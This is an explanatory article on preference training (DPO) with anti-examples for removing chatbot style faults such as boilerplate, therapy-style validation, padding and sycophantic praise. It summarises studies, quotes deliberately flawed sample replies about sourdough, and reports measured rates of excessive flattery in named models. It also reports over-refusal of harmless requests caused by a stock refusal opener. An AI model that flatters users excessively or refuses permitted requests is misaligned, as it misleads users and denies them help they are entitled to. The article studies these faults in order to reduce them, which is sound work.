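$\mathcal{L}_{\text{end}}$ is the SFT loss on the final answers, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the part of the training loss being examined. A positive $\delta$ means that this part moves the model towards its final answers. Because gradients add up, the researchers could calculate $\delta$ separately for the push towards the chosen responses and the push away from the rejected ones.

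Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, was trained with DPO on UltraFeedback. On new prompts of the same kind, most of the model's movement towards its final answers came from the chosen responses, and the rejected ones did not clearly move it that way. On prompts from HH-RLHF, a different dataset, the chosen responses at first moved the model towards its final answers while the rejected ones moved it away. Later in training, these effects reversed. Qwen3-1.7B showed a similar change.

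Part of the loss can be useful even when its $\delta$ is negative. Removing the rejected responses early in training lowered the model's win rate, and so did removing the chosen ones late, although each was working against the final answers at that stage. Wang and colleagues conclude that each half restrains the other. They also found that gradually shifting the weight from the chosen responses to the rejected ones during training beat standard DPO on AlpacaEval.

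The pattern depends on the training method. With a method that uses only bad examples to make a model forget certain information, those examples consistently moved the model towards its final answers, meaning the ones it writes after training. With PPO and GRPO, two related reinforcement learning algorithms, the penalties for poor answers consistently moved the model away from its final answers, which may help it keep exploring alternatives. The final answers can be good or bad, so $\delta$ measures the direction of change, not improvement.

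### How far the three positions conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from what each experiment left unchanged. Hamdan and Yuret's score is the gap between two models, and when they removed the right-answer copy, the original Mistral took its place. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, the good solutions came from the model's existing ability at mathematics. Bad answers can do the teaching when the model can already produce good ones and is likely to produce them instead.

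The supporters of the chosen response and of the gap also agree on several points. Both find that the two responses must differ, that widening the difference eventually stops helping, and that chosen responses well below the model's own level give poor results. They disagree about how far a model can surpass the chosen responses. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* calls it unreasonable to expect a model to write much better answers than those responses. But in Geng and colleagues' main experiment, Qwen 2.5 3B wrote the chosen responses and scored 17.8 on AlpacaEval 2, while the Tülu model trained on them scored 36.1. That is almost the same as the 36.5 that the same starting model reached when trained on pairs of the best and worst UltraFeedback responses. Geng and colleagues used about six times as many prompts, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it does show that a model can score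 much higher than the one that wrote its chosen responses.

The quality of the chosen responses is a good guide to the result in many datasets, but it is not a strict limit. In the bold-headings example, the model learned to write 81 sections, although no response in the pairs had that many. According to a theorem in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, DPO can't change the probability of a good response that the dataset doesn't cover. But the theorem treats each response separately, whereas a network uses the same parameters for all of them, so a preference for three sections over two can extend to any number of sections.

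### When only the manner differs

An anti-example is meant to be as good as the chosen response, so a judge rating overall quality might see no gap between them. Such a pair may still teach a lot, because the effect seems to depend on how consistently the pairs differ in the feature the trainer cares about. In the bold headings experiment, the responses differed by one section, which has little to do with quality, and the effect was enormous. Taken literally, the 0.55 threshold would mean that pairs with no quality gap teach almost nothing, but it describes pairs from different Qwen models, whose answers differ in many ways at once.

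The row of the headings table in which two-section answers were chosen over three-section ones is the closest of these results to a test of anti-examples, because it trains the model to use fewer sections. Imitating two-section answers reduced the model's sections from 5.9 to 2.9. Adding rejected responses with three sections reduced them to 1.1, fewer than in the chosen responses. So the rejected responses had an effect that imitation alone did not. But this result covers only one small model and one formatting habit, and a phrase such as "Great question!" may behave differently.

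The result also points to a risk, because the pairs showed the model which way to change but not how far. That is harmless for faults with a natural minimum, such as greetings, since a model can't write fewer than zero. Padding is riskier. If the shorter reply wins in every pair, the model could learn to leave out the advice about pressing the dough along with the filler. A trainer could guard against this by including some pairs in which the rejected reply is too short.

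The two harmful Qwen datasets point to another danger. If a trainer asks a large model to write both a plain reply and a boilerplate version, both answers may be much better than the small model's own and almost equal in quality, like the pairs from the 72-billion- and 32-billion-parameter models. But those models wrote independently, so their answers shared little text. An anti-example that keeps the chosen reply's advice nearly word for word should avoid most of the damage.

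The quality of the chosen response should matter less when the rejected response is otherwise similar, because whatever the two share mostly cancels out. The chosen response still has to show what should replace the fault, especially if the model would otherwise replace one stock phrase with another. This is a prediction, since no one seems to have varied the quality of the chosen responses while keeping the difference in style constant.

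Wang and colleagues' results suggest that a trainer should also test for the fault on unfamiliar prompts. If style behaves like the general preferences they studied, the chosen responses may be the main reason a model trained on cooking questions answers them plainly, while the anti-examples may have more effect on its answers about tax or grief. Testing only on cooking questions would then make the anti-examples look less useful than they are.

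## How are competent rejected responses produced?

Trainers usually have a language model produce anti-examples rather than write thousands by hand. The model can add a fault to a good answer or answer without the instruction that produces the good style. It can also revise a faulty draft, which becomes the rejected response, or answer the same question under two opposite prompts. The two answers in a pair may differ in more than style, and the trained model can learn from those other differences too.

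### Adding a fault to a finished answer

The most direct method is to give a model a plain answer and ask it to add one fault and change nothing else. Models rarely do this without making other changes. In the sourdough pair, the rejected reply adds ten words of boilerplate, but it also changes "a few more hours" to "a few hours more". Over thousands of pairs, small changes like this can form a pattern of their own.

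Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) dealt with this problem while testing reward models in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They studied five faults: unnecessary length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each fault, GPT-4o answered 100 questions, rewrote each answer to add the fault, and then rewrote that version to remove it. The researchers compared the faulty version with this restored version rather than with the original answer.

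Suppose a reward model gives the original answer the score $s$, the fault changes the score by $f$, and GPT-4o's incidental rewording changes it by $e$. The faulty version scores $s+f+e$, so comparing it with the original would measure $f+e$. The restored version scores about $s+e$, so comparing the faulty version with it isolates $f$. This works only if rewording a text twice changes its score about as much as rewording it once.

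Three people also judged each pair. On average, the reward models disagreed with the majority on 39.4% of pairs. The preference data used to train the reward models may be part of the cause. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from that data, people chose the list 65.5% of the time when only one answer was a list.

To correct the reward models, the researchers took pairs from the same data in which neither answer had the fault and had GPT-4o add it to only the rejected answer. They fine-tuned four open reward models on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs for each fault. The models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap between how often the models preferred the faulty version and how often people did fell from 20.5 points to 10.0. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

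| Fault | Change in preference for the faulty version (points) | Change in disagreement with people (points) | 95% interval for disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Lists | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |

Nearly all of the improvement in agreement comes from jargon and vagueness. For the other three faults, the interval includes zero. Training one set of reward models against length, jargon and vagueness together, with 500 pairs for each, reduced their preference for jargon from 47.5% to about 23%, close to the 20.9% for people, so one dataset can cover several faults.

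The rejected answers in these training pairs are not strict anti-examples, because each had already lost to the chosen answer for some other reason before GPT-4o added the fault. Adding the fault to a copy of the chosen answer would have made the fault the main difference. GPT-4o also reworded only the rejected side, so the reward models could have learned to mark down GPT-4o's wording. The test could not have revealed this, because GPT-4o had reworded both versions there. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not train a chat model, so their results show how reward models score answers, not what a model writes.

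### When people like the fault

The reward models preferred the list version of an answer 89.5% of the time, and people preferred it about as often. Training against lists therefore increased the reward models' disagreement with people from 12.6% to 17.3%. Disagreement over sycophancy also rose, from 40.6% to 44.4%. People chose the sycophantic version about half the time, slightly more often than the reward models did before the extra training.

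The human verdicts on some faults are weak evidence, though. Bharadwaj and colleagues measure agreement between judges by counting a unanimous verdict as 1 and a two-to-one verdict as two thirds. Three people tossing coins would average 75% on this measure. The judges averaged 71.9% on length and 74.1% on sycophancy, so the majority verdict on any single pair is close to chance. Agreement on vagueness was higher, at 85.7%, but the researchers judged those pairs themselves.

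A trainer may have good reasons to remove flattery that half of all readers enjoy. But that is a decision about what the model should be like, and a trainer who assumes users agree with it may be surprised by their reaction.

### Withholding the style instruction

A second method is to take one answer from a model given a description of the desired style and the other from a model without that description, so neither answer has to be rewritten.

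Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, used this method to give small chat models a personality. They wrote a "constitution" for each of 11 characters, including a sarcastic, a poetic and a sycophantic one. Each constitution lists about ten first-person statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter". A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, produced the chosen responses by answering a set of prompts with the constitution in its system prompt. The rejected responses came from the student model (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B or Gemma 3 4B), which answered the same prompts without the constitution.

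The student model writes the rejected responses, so they are competent answers in its default style. No one has to list the faults of that style, which helps if the trainer can describe the target better than the problem. But the teacher model writes the chosen responses, so the pairs also reflect differences between the two models in length, vocabulary and knowledge, along with the intended difference in character.

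The researchers wrote several prompts for each statement in a constitution, had another model produce many more like them, and added a general collection of prompts. They report that the prompts related to the constitution greatly reduced the amount of data needed. A trainer who wanted to remove therapy-style phrasing could similarly use prompts likely to elicit it, such as a practical question from someone who mentions being tired.

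The formula in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* shows that when the rejected responses come from the reference model and $\beta$ is 1, the model that minimises the DPO loss writes exactly like the source of the chosen responses. Imitation has the same goal. Maiya and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1, which greatly exaggerates any difference between teacher and student. If the teacher jokes in 60% of its answers and the student in 30%, the student would joke in practically every answer at the optimum. Real training stops well short of the optimum, and the researchers also added a penalty for drifting from the reference model and a small imitation term on the chosen responses. Still, the calculation suggests that this kind of data pushes the student towards caricature, and that the trainer has to limit this effect in other ways.

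To test the result, Maiya and colleagues repeatedly gave a model two words for traits, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told it to adopt one without revealing its choice. A judge model then guessed the choice from the answer. After training, the models chose traits that fitted their constitution more often and opposing traits less often. The three students also became more alike, with the average correlation between their rankings of about 150 traits rising from 0.44 to 0.87. But between the preference training and this test, each model also had a round of SFT on 12,000 texts in which it described itself or talked with a copy of itself. The results therefore can't be attributed to the preference pairs alone.

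#### One model on both sides

A trainer can avoid the differences between teacher and student by using one model to write both the chosen and rejected responses. *Structured Style-Rewrite with Chain-of-Thought Planning for Low-Resource Character Dialogue* comes closer to this. Its SFT model, Qwen3-1.7B, rewrote neutral Chinese sentences in the voices of eight fictional characters, and it wrote the rejected lines from a prompt without the character's typical vocabulary.

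The study added two safeguards. First, it dropped any pair whose length ratio fell outside 0.6 to 1.5, so that the model would have less to gain from changing its length. Second, it copied the chosen side's reasoning into the rejected side. The model reasoned in writing before it produced each line, and removing the vocabulary from the prompt changed that reasoning too, so DPO could separate the two sides from the reasoning alone. Identical text at the start of both answers cancels in the DPO gradient, which leaves only the finished lines to learn from. The rejected side then contains a plan for the right style followed by a line that fails to carry it out, which was the fault that the training was meant to correct.

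The main measure was similarity to the character's typical lines, with a score of zero for any line that strayed too far from the original meaning. SFT alone and DPO without shared reasoning both scored 0.610, although the DPO model learned to separate every training pair within 60 steps. DPO with shared reasoning scored 0.632, a small gain on a test of only 150 sentences. The result without shared reasoning shows that a model can learn to tell chosen from rejected responses perfectly without writing any better. The score that DPO assigns to the chosen responses also fell during training, a sign of likelihood displacement.

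### Keeping the draft after a revision

A preference pair can also be made by starting with a faulty answer and improving it. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a model criticises and revises its answers according to written principles. Anthropic originally used the revisions for SFT and then collected separate preference pairs. *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* (Castricato, Lile et al., 2024) instead uses each draft and its revision as a preference pair, a method it calls Direct Principle Feedback.

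Their problem was avoiding a topic, not a style. A system prompt tells a chatbot not to mention one thing and to discuss an alternative instead. For example, an adviser on British universities must not discuss American ones. The researchers built their data in five steps:

1. GPT-4 proposed about 2,500 pairs of rivals, such as Nike and Adidas, and the researchers checked them.
2. A 70-billion-parameter model, StableBeluga2, planned a conversation in which the chatbot would end up mentioning the forbidden rival, and then wrote it.
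3. The same model criticised the chatbot's last reply and rewrote it without the forbidden rival.
4. Automatic filters removed a conversation if the chatbot had mentioned the rival too early, if the draft reply didn't mention it, or if the revised reply still did.
5. DPO used the revised reply as the chosen response and the draft as the rejected one.

The two conversations in each pair are identical up to the last reply, but the revising model can change any amount of that reply, so this method controls the pair less tightly than adding a fault to a finished answer. The researchers also had to hide the plan from the revising model, because the model tended to leave the forbidden rival in when it could see that the plan called for it. Anyone producing anti-examples this way should likewise remove the request for boilerplate before asking for a plain revision.

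The final dataset had 162,000 conversations. The researchers trained two sizes of OpenHermes, an open chat model, and tested them on rivals that weren't in the training data. The table shows how often each model mentioned the forbidden rival.

| Model | Without the instruction (%) | With the instruction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes 7B | 33 | 36 |
| OpenHermes 7B after training | 34 | 17 |
| OpenHermes 13B | 34 | 34 |
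| OpenHermes 13B after training | 34 | 15 |
| GPT-4 | 33 | 13 |

Before training, telling OpenHermes not to mention something had no useful effect. After training, the instruction halved the mentions, while the rate of mentions without the instruction stayed the same. This means the models had learned to follow the instruction rather than to avoid particular topics altogether. General quality changed little on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, where the smaller model rose from 5.19 to 5.28 and the larger one fell from 6.28 to 6.09.

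A revision can introduce new faults. Castricato and colleagues praise one trained model's reply that begins, "I am sorry, but I am not an expert in photography." The reply avoids the forbidden topic, but it uses a stock apology that a trainer removing boilerplate would not want. The revising model may well have written similar apologies in the chosen responses.

Castricato and colleagues did not compare DPO with SFT on the revisions, which they considered unsuitable for imitation. The Qwen3-8B experiment on sycophancy included that comparison, but it used the model's own drafts, whereas Castricato and colleagues used drafts from a larger model that was following a plan to misbehave.

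### Opposite prompts to one model

In *RLCD*, Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) had one model write both responses in each pair from opposite prompts. To train for harmlessness, for example, they put "harmless" in brackets next to the assistant's name in one prompt and "harmful" in the other. The response to the positive prompt automatically became the chosen one. They used the pairs to train a preference model, whose scores then guided PPO, so this wasn't a test of DPO.

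"RLCD: Reinforcement Learning from Contrastive Distillation for Language Model Alignment" gives two rules for writing the pair of prompts that produce the preferred and rejected responses. The positive prompt should be more likely to produce the desired quality, and the two prompts should otherwise look as similar as possible. The paper reports that the second rule often deserves more attention than the first. A trainer who wants less boilerplate might ask for "a plain answer" and "a chatty answer", rather than pairing a short request with a long list of prohibitions.

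Yang and colleagues compared their method with two others. One trained the model to imitate the answers to the positive prompt, with no rejected responses. The other sampled two answers to the same neutral prompt and used a language model to choose between them. They trained LLaMA-7B in every case, on data generated by either LLaMA-7B itself or the larger LLaMA-30B. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the output of the model trained with opposite prompts.

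| Compared with | Model that wrote the data | Harmlessness (%) | Helpfulness (%) | Story outlines (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | LLaMA-7B | 69.7 | 89.5 | 71.8 |
| Imitation | LLaMA-30B | 64.5 | 74.9 | 62.2 |
| AI-labelled pairs | LLaMA-7B | 84.8 | 85.4 | 78.5 |
| AI-labelled pairs | LLaMA-30B | 60.3 | 47.8 | 35.9 |

The method beat imitation on all three tasks, although human judges saw almost no difference in harmlessness when LLaMA-7B generated the data. Its model also went through more stages of training than the imitation model, so the rejected responses may not explain all of the improvement. The method's advantage over AI-labelled pairs mostly disappeared when the larger model generated the data.

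A further experiment suggests why. The researchers kept the same answers but had the language model decide which was better, instead of labelling them by the prompts that produced them. With LLaMA-7B this made the results much worse. With LLaMA-30B it made little difference on harmlessness and helpfulness, and it improved the outlines. A weak model can write better and worse answers on request before it can judge which is better, while a stronger one can do both. The models trainers would now use to produce data are probably strong enough to do both, so it makes sense to check the labels. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) makes the same objection to RLCD, that an opposite prompt doesn't guarantee a worse answer, and has the model score each pair as well.

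Matching the prompts doesn't ensure that the answers match, either. Asked what Thomas Edison invented, the imitation model wrote "The light bulb." The model trained on opposite prompts wrote a long paragraph that returned to the light bulb several times and wrongly credited him with the video camera. Yang and colleagues present the long answer as more comprehensive. The prompts for helpful answers may have produced longer responses than the prompts for unhelpful ones, and the preference model may have learned to favour length, which would work against a trainer who wants to remove padding.

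### The model's own answers or written ones

A trainer can have another model write anti-examples with any chosen fault, but on-policy answers, which the model in training writes itself, contain the faults it actually has. There are several indirect reasons to prefer on-policy answers. For example, DITTO, a method that trained a model on seven texts by one author, did better with fresh drafts from the current model than with a fixed set.

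*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) investigates when it helps to train on fresh answers from the current model and when it helps to lower the probability of bad answers. Its experiments on length are the closest to style. In one, the shorter answer in each pair was always chosen. DPO on fixed pairs shortened the model's answers much more than SFT on the chosen answers did, and DPO on fresh answers worked faster and better still. In another, the answer closer to average length was chosen. The model already wrote answers of about that length, and all the methods did about equally well.

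They conclude that using fresh answers and training against bad ones both help most when the desired answers are unlikely under the original model, and that the two benefits add up. A third experiment made the fixed data unlike the model's own output by truncating 95% of the answers to random, mostly short lengths. Fresh answers had a larger advantage in this experiment, which suggests that they help most when the fixed data is unlike what the model writes.

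These results apply only partly to style. The fixed answers were ordinary samples or shortened ones, not competent answers with a deliberate fault. In the first experiment, an empty answer would have scored perfectly. Tajwar and colleagues measured average length, which is a good measure of a habit that affects most answers but would barely change if training removed a fault that appears in 2% of them.

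*Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) trained models to write book reviews in the manner of particular Amazon users. The rejected responses were either real reviews by other users or reviews written by a language model. With standard DPO, the real reviews gave better results on all three measures of word overlap with the user's own review, including the main one, ROUGE-1 (0.360 versus 0.332). With two other methods, CoPE and DICE, the machine-written reviews did better on two of the three measures. Neither source was clearly better overall. The real reviews also differed from the user's own in opinion and content, and word overlap is a rough measure of style.

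DPO's formula doesn't prevent a model from learning a chosen answer that it would almost never write, though such an answer may be hard to reach. *P$^2$-DPO* (2026), a study of hallucination in models that process images, argues that DPO can't learn from such answers. It counts an answer as on-policy if the reference model gives it more than a negligible probability, and argues that the gradient vanishes when the chosen answer falls below this level, because the ratio of new to old probability goes to infinity. But the model being trained starts out identical to the reference model, so the ratio begins at 1 for every answer, however rare, and the gradient shrinks only after training has raised the answer's probability.

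The definition is still useful because it depends on how likely the student is to produce the text, not on who wrote it. "Great question!" is a likely opening for many chat models, even when a person or another model typed it. But a much larger model might write an elaborate flattering paragraph that the student would never write. Lowering that paragraph's probability would achieve little and could cause the squeezing effect. A trainer can check for this by comparing the average log-probability per token of the written anti-examples with that of the student's own answers. The average is a better measure than the probability of the whole answer, which is tiny for any long text.

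The choice between collecting faulty drafts and adding faults to good answers should depend on how common the fault is. If boilerplate opens 60% of a model's answers, 1,000 of its drafts will contain about 600 natural anti-examples, and there is little reason to invent any. If a fault appears in 2% of answers, 1,000 drafts will contain about 20. The trainer could then have a model add the fault to 1,000 good answers, or generate 50,000 drafts and keep the faulty ones. The second option takes more computing time but shows the fault as it occurs in the model's own writing.

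The trainer can then have an editor, human or machine, remove only the fault from each faulty draft. The draft becomes the rejected response and the edited version the chosen one. This combines on-policy rejected responses with pairs that share most of their text. No experiment described here has tested the combination on a style fault, but there is some evidence for each part. The Qwen3-8B sycophancy experiment used the model's own drafts with revisions, and in the character dialogue study, sharing text between the two responses helped.

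The drafts also go out of date as the model changes. Tajwar and colleagues found that PPO did about as well with eight updates on each batch of answers as with one, so the model doesn't need to generate new answers at every step. Collecting drafts again after each round of training would catch any new stock phrases.

### Checking a finished pair

Whatever method produced it, a pair should pass five checks before training:

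1. **The fault is on one side only.** Discard the pair if the rejected answer lacks the fault or the chosen answer still has it. A text search is enough for stock phrases, but flattery and vagueness need a reader or a judge model.
2. **The facts are the same.** List the claims and pieces of advice in each answer and compare the lists. A rejected sourdough reply that leaves out the dent test fails this check.
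3. **The lengths are similar.** Check the average as well as each pair. The boilerplate sourdough reply has 65 words and the plain one has 55, which is well within a limit of 0.6 to 1.5. But the rejected answer shouldn't be the longer one in every pair.
4. **The format is the same.** Both answers should use the same kind of headings, lists and paragraphs, unless format is the fault.
5. **Blind raters find the rejected answer competent.** Show them the answer by itself, mixed in with chosen answers and a few plainly bad ones, without naming the fault. Ask whether it is correct and useful. If the rejected answers fail more often than the chosen ones, adding the fault has damaged them. Then show a sample of complete pairs and ask which answer the raters prefer. If most of them prefer the rejected one, as people did with lists, the trainer should reconsider whether it has a fault at all.

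## How is each common fault written into an otherwise good answer?

The plain sourdough reply is a convenient base for anti-examples because a trainer can add a fault around its four sentences without changing the advice. The user's loaf came out dense after proofing for two hours at 18 °C, and they suspect the flour. In the rejected responses below, the added words are in italics and the rest is the plain reply word for word.

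Training on pairs that target only one fault can make a model overcorrect. DPO favours any move away from the rejected answers and sets no stopping point, so a model trained to prefer two bold headings to three ended up using about one. Training only against boilerplate could similarly make a model curt. A counter-pair guards against this because its rejected response has the opposite fault. Its chosen response may even contain something that appears in the rejected responses of other pairs, such as a word of sympathy.

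### Assistant boilerplate

All four added sentences here would work just as well in a reply about tax returns:

> *Certainly! Here's some information that may help.* The flour is probably fine. Two hours at 18 °C is too short for sourdough, which rises slowly in a cool room, and underproofed dough bakes dense. Next time, you could wait until a dent from your finger springs back slowly. That may take a few more hours, or less time in a warmer spot. *I hope this helps! Let me know if you have any other questions.*

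The wording should vary from pair to pair, because a stock opener can affect a model's decisions as well as its tone. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, studied the apology that opens many refusals, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request". They trained four small open models through SFT on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests. Most of the original answers to the harmful requests had a stock refusal followed by an explanation of the danger. They made versions of these answers with other openers or none, then tested the models on harmless requests that sound alarming, such as how to blow up a balloon. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

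| Answers to harmful requests in training | Harmless requests answered, XSTest-Safe (%) | Harmless requests answered, OKTest (%) | Harmful requests answered, MaliciousInstruct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 71 | 60 | 6 |
| One of 15 refusal statements, then explanation | 55 | 55 | 2 |
| "Thank you for asking!", then explanation | 44 | 46 | 4 |
| Standard refusal statement, then explanation | 39 | 41 | 2 |

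Fifteen different refusal statements did less damage than the standard one. "Thank you for asking!" did almost as much damage, though it has nothing to do with refusing. The phrase seems to have appeared only at the start of answers to harmful requests, so the model could have learned to connect alarming words with the phrase, and the phrase with a refusal.

A further test supports this explanation, though not perfectly. Kim and Kim kept the refusal statement only for requests that contained one particular word. When that word was "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless requests containing it, down from 88%. But the share of harmless requests about money that it answered also fell, from 60% to 42%, whichever of the other words was chosen, so the effect could spread to requests without the chosen word.

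These models learned to imitate the opener, whereas preference training would make it less likely, so the finding applies most directly to chosen responses. If every chosen reply began by saying that an ingredient wasn't the problem, the trainer might replace one template with another. Varying the boilerplate in the rejected replies makes it harder for the model to tell them from the chosen ones by a single phrase.

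#### A stock construction

Boilerplate can also be a sentence pattern whose words change. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, counted "rather than" in 4,744 papers on natural language processing from 2019 and 1,821 from 2026. The rate rose from 0.13 to 0.99 per 1,000 words. They also gave OpenAI models the titles and abstracts of 200 of the 2019 papers and had them write the rest. The recent GPT-6-sol used the phrase 1.98 times per 1,000 words, while the older GPT-4o used it 0.08 times, close to the human authors' 0.11.

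Two of the researchers then labelled 1,000 uses without knowing which papers they came from. One found 1.6% of the 2019 uses and 11.5% of the 2026 uses annoying, while the other found 0% and 8.3%. Only 19 uses annoyed both. The average 2026 paper has eight uses, so they estimate that about half of the 2026 papers contain at least one that would annoy a given reader.

A single contrast can look careful, so this kind of fault is hard to catch when comparing two short answers. Zamaraeva and colleagues suspect that preference training created the habit for this reason. In two datasets judged by people, the odds that a response won were 37% and 24% higher when it contained "rather than", after allowing for length. In two datasets judged by language models, the odds were 1% lower in one and 9% higher in the other. Instructions may contribute too. In a collection of answers from 2023 models, a system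 prompt that asked for honesty raised the odds of the phrase by 15% compared with one that asked for helpfulness.

In one test, however, preference training did not make the phrase more common. The test used Tülu 3 8B, an open model whose developers published a version from each stage of training. In papers based on 2026 abstracts, the phrase's rate fell from 0.44 per 1,000 words after SFT to 0.22 after preference training. The model used the phrase in only a few papers, so this evidence is thin, but it does show that preference training need not produce the habit.

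The annoying contrasts also tended to present the rejected alternative less favourably, and sometimes nobody would defend it. "Good bread comes from patience rather than blind luck" rejects a view that nobody raised, so it belongs in an anti-example. But if a user thinks the flour ruined their sourdough, "the proofing time, not the flour" corrects that belief. That contrast belongs in the chosen response of a counter-pair, so that the model keeps using useful contrasts.

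Other forms of the construction need their own anti-examples. When GPT-6-sol revised its papers after a critical review, its use of "rather than" fell from 1.98 to 1.84 per 1,000 words, while "X, not Y" rose from 1.23 to 1.77. Nobody had told it to avoid either form, and it seldom swapped one for the other within a sentence. Still, a trainer who counted only "rather than" would have seen an improvement, even though the two forms combined had become more common.

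#### Guarding against curtness

Removing boilerplate might make a model curt, because preference training can overshoot, but neither study measured this. Kim and Kim did find that without the refusal statement, Llama answered 6% of the requests in MaliciousInstruct, up from 2%, and Mistral 7B answered 6%, up from 0%.

A counter-pair against curtness can use the original sourdough prompt, with the plain reply as the chosen response. The rejected response gives the same advice in clipped fragments:

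> Probably not the flour. Two hours at 18 °C, too short. Cool room, slow rise, dense loaf. Next time, wait till a finger dent springs back slowly. Maybe a few more hours. Less if warmer.

The plain reply now beats both a version that is too chatty and one that is too abrupt. A few pairs should also cover prompts where a stock phrase is the right answer. If the user only says thanks, "You're welcome" should beat another paragraph about proofing.

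### Therapy-style phrasing

The sourdough prompt mentions no feelings, but a reply can still supply some:

> *It sounds like this has been really frustrating, and those feelings are completely valid.* The flour is probably fine. Two hours at 18 °C is too short for sourdough, which rises slowly in a cool room, and underproofed dough bakes dense. Next time, you could wait until a dent from your finger springs back slowly. That may take a few more hours, or less time in a warmer spot. *Be gentle with yourself as you work through this. You're not alone.*

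Emotional validation differs from flattery. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) classes "I understand why you feel that way" as emotional validation because it accepts a feeling without judging the user or their work, whereas "That is a brilliant insight" is praise. The two can occur together, but a trainer who wants to know which one a set of pairs has removed should write them into separate anti-examples.

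#### What counsellors prefer

Validation is a fault only where nobody needs it, and in counselling it is part of a good answer. *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills* (Zhang, Eack and Chen, 2025) describes a preference dataset built from 26,483 messages from people describing their problems. For each message, four models from a pool of 20 each wrote a reply as a therapist. GPT-4o scored the replies from 1 to 5 on seven principles that the researchers had developed with professors of social work and psychiatry. The first principle, empathy, requires a reply to acknowledge and validate the client's feelings. Others include clarity, safety and support for the client's own decisions.

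The researchers formed training pairs from replies whose average scores differed by at least one point. Two psychotherapists judged 200 pairs from the dataset and agreed with each other on 174. One therapist's choices matched the dataset's labels on 184 pairs, and the other's on 170.

Preference data of this kind may be one source of therapy-style phrasing. It teaches a model that validating responses are preferred, and the model could then validate feelings even when answering a question about bread. This is a hypothesis, and the dataset can't show how often chatbots validate feelings that nobody has mentioned, since it contains only people seeking help. Training against a related fault doesn't always remove the phrasing. The Qwen3-8B model that learned to avoid sycophancy still told a user that it understood their dislike of a maths solution.

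Zhang and colleagues also compare better and worse sympathy, using the example of a client who fears that people are trying to poison them. They praise their own trained model for acknowledging the fear in detail and asking about particular symptoms, and fault GPT-4o for validating the client's feelings in more general terms. This is one selected case, and the preferred reply also offers to "create a safe space", which would suit almost any client. Still, the principle that sympathy should refer to something the user has said is useful for writing chosen responses.

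#### Guarding against coldness

If every pair in a set rejects sympathy, the model may stop offering it to people who need it. This risk is also an inference, though an easy one to guard against. Suppose the user asks the same sourdough question but adds that the recipe was their mother's and that the bread is for her funeral on Saturday. The plain reply, which wins in the other pairs, is now the rejected response. The chosen response adds two sentences to it:

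> *I'm so sorry about your mother. Baking her bread for Saturday is a lovely way to remember her.* The flour is probably fine. Two hours at 18 °C is too short for sourdough, which rises slowly in a cool room, and underproofed dough bakes dense. Next time, you could wait until a dent from your finger springs back slowly. That may take a few more hours, or less time in a warmer spot.

The same prompt can support another pair, with this reply as the chosen response and one that begins "Your feelings are completely valid, and you're not alone" as the rejected response. Both replies are warm, so the pair can teach the model to prefer warmth that fits the situation. Milder cases belong in the set too. For example, a user who says they are fed up after their fifth dense loaf might reasonably get half a sentence of sympathy.

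### Sycophantic praise

A trainer can add praise to a reply without touching its facts:

> *You clearly have a real baker's instinct, and looking for the cause this carefully is impressive.* The flour is probably fine. Two hours at 18 °C is too short for sourdough, which rises slowly in a cool room, and underproofed dough bakes dense. Next time, you could wait until a dent from your finger springs back slowly. That may take a few more hours, or less time in a warmer spot. *Someone with your eye for detail should be very proud.*

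The reply correctly tells the user that their guess is probably wrong, but it also flatters them. The added words praise the person ("a real baker's instinct") and the process ("looking for the cause this carefully"). Flattery can also praise an outcome, as in "That's a strong argument". A varied set of anti-examples would include all three kinds.

#### When praise is excessive

"Great job!" may suit a child who has solved a simple sum and sound absurd to an engineer who has done the same. Vennemeyer and colleagues therefore compare the amount of praise in a reply, $P$, with the amount that the situation warrants, $W$. For each type of praise, the excess is

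$$X = \max(0,\; P - W), \qquad W = \alpha\,\sigma\big(\beta_0 + \beta_1 (V - E)\big)$$

Here $V$ is the quality of the user's contribution and $E$ is the quality expected from that user, both between 0 and 1. The constants $\alpha$, $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$ are fitted to human judgments. If a five-year-old has an expected score of 0.2 and an engineer has one of 0.95, a correct answer exceeds the expected score by 0.8 for the child and 0.05 for the engineer.

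The measure matched the researchers' own labels well. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen excessive reply above an acceptable one, was 0.919. A GPT-5.4 judge scored only 0.700 on the same task, so a general-purpose judge isn't reliable enough to filter pairs for flattery. The labels are debatable, however. Two experienced schoolteachers who labelled replies independently agreed only moderately with the researchers, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.454, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

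By this measure, excessive praise appeared in 12.0% of replies from Claude Sonnet 4.6, 15.1% from GPT-5.4, 29.0% from Qwen3 30B and 32.3% from DeepSeek V4 Flash. The rates varied widely by subject. Claude Sonnet 4.6 praised excessively in 41.9% of replies about moral reasoning, 1.3% about economics and 0.3% about chemistry. On moral reasoning, GPT-5.4 did so in 53.9% of replies and DeepSeek V4 Flash in 67.7%. Every prompt asked the model to respond to a user's answer or statement, so the rates may not hold for ordinary chat.

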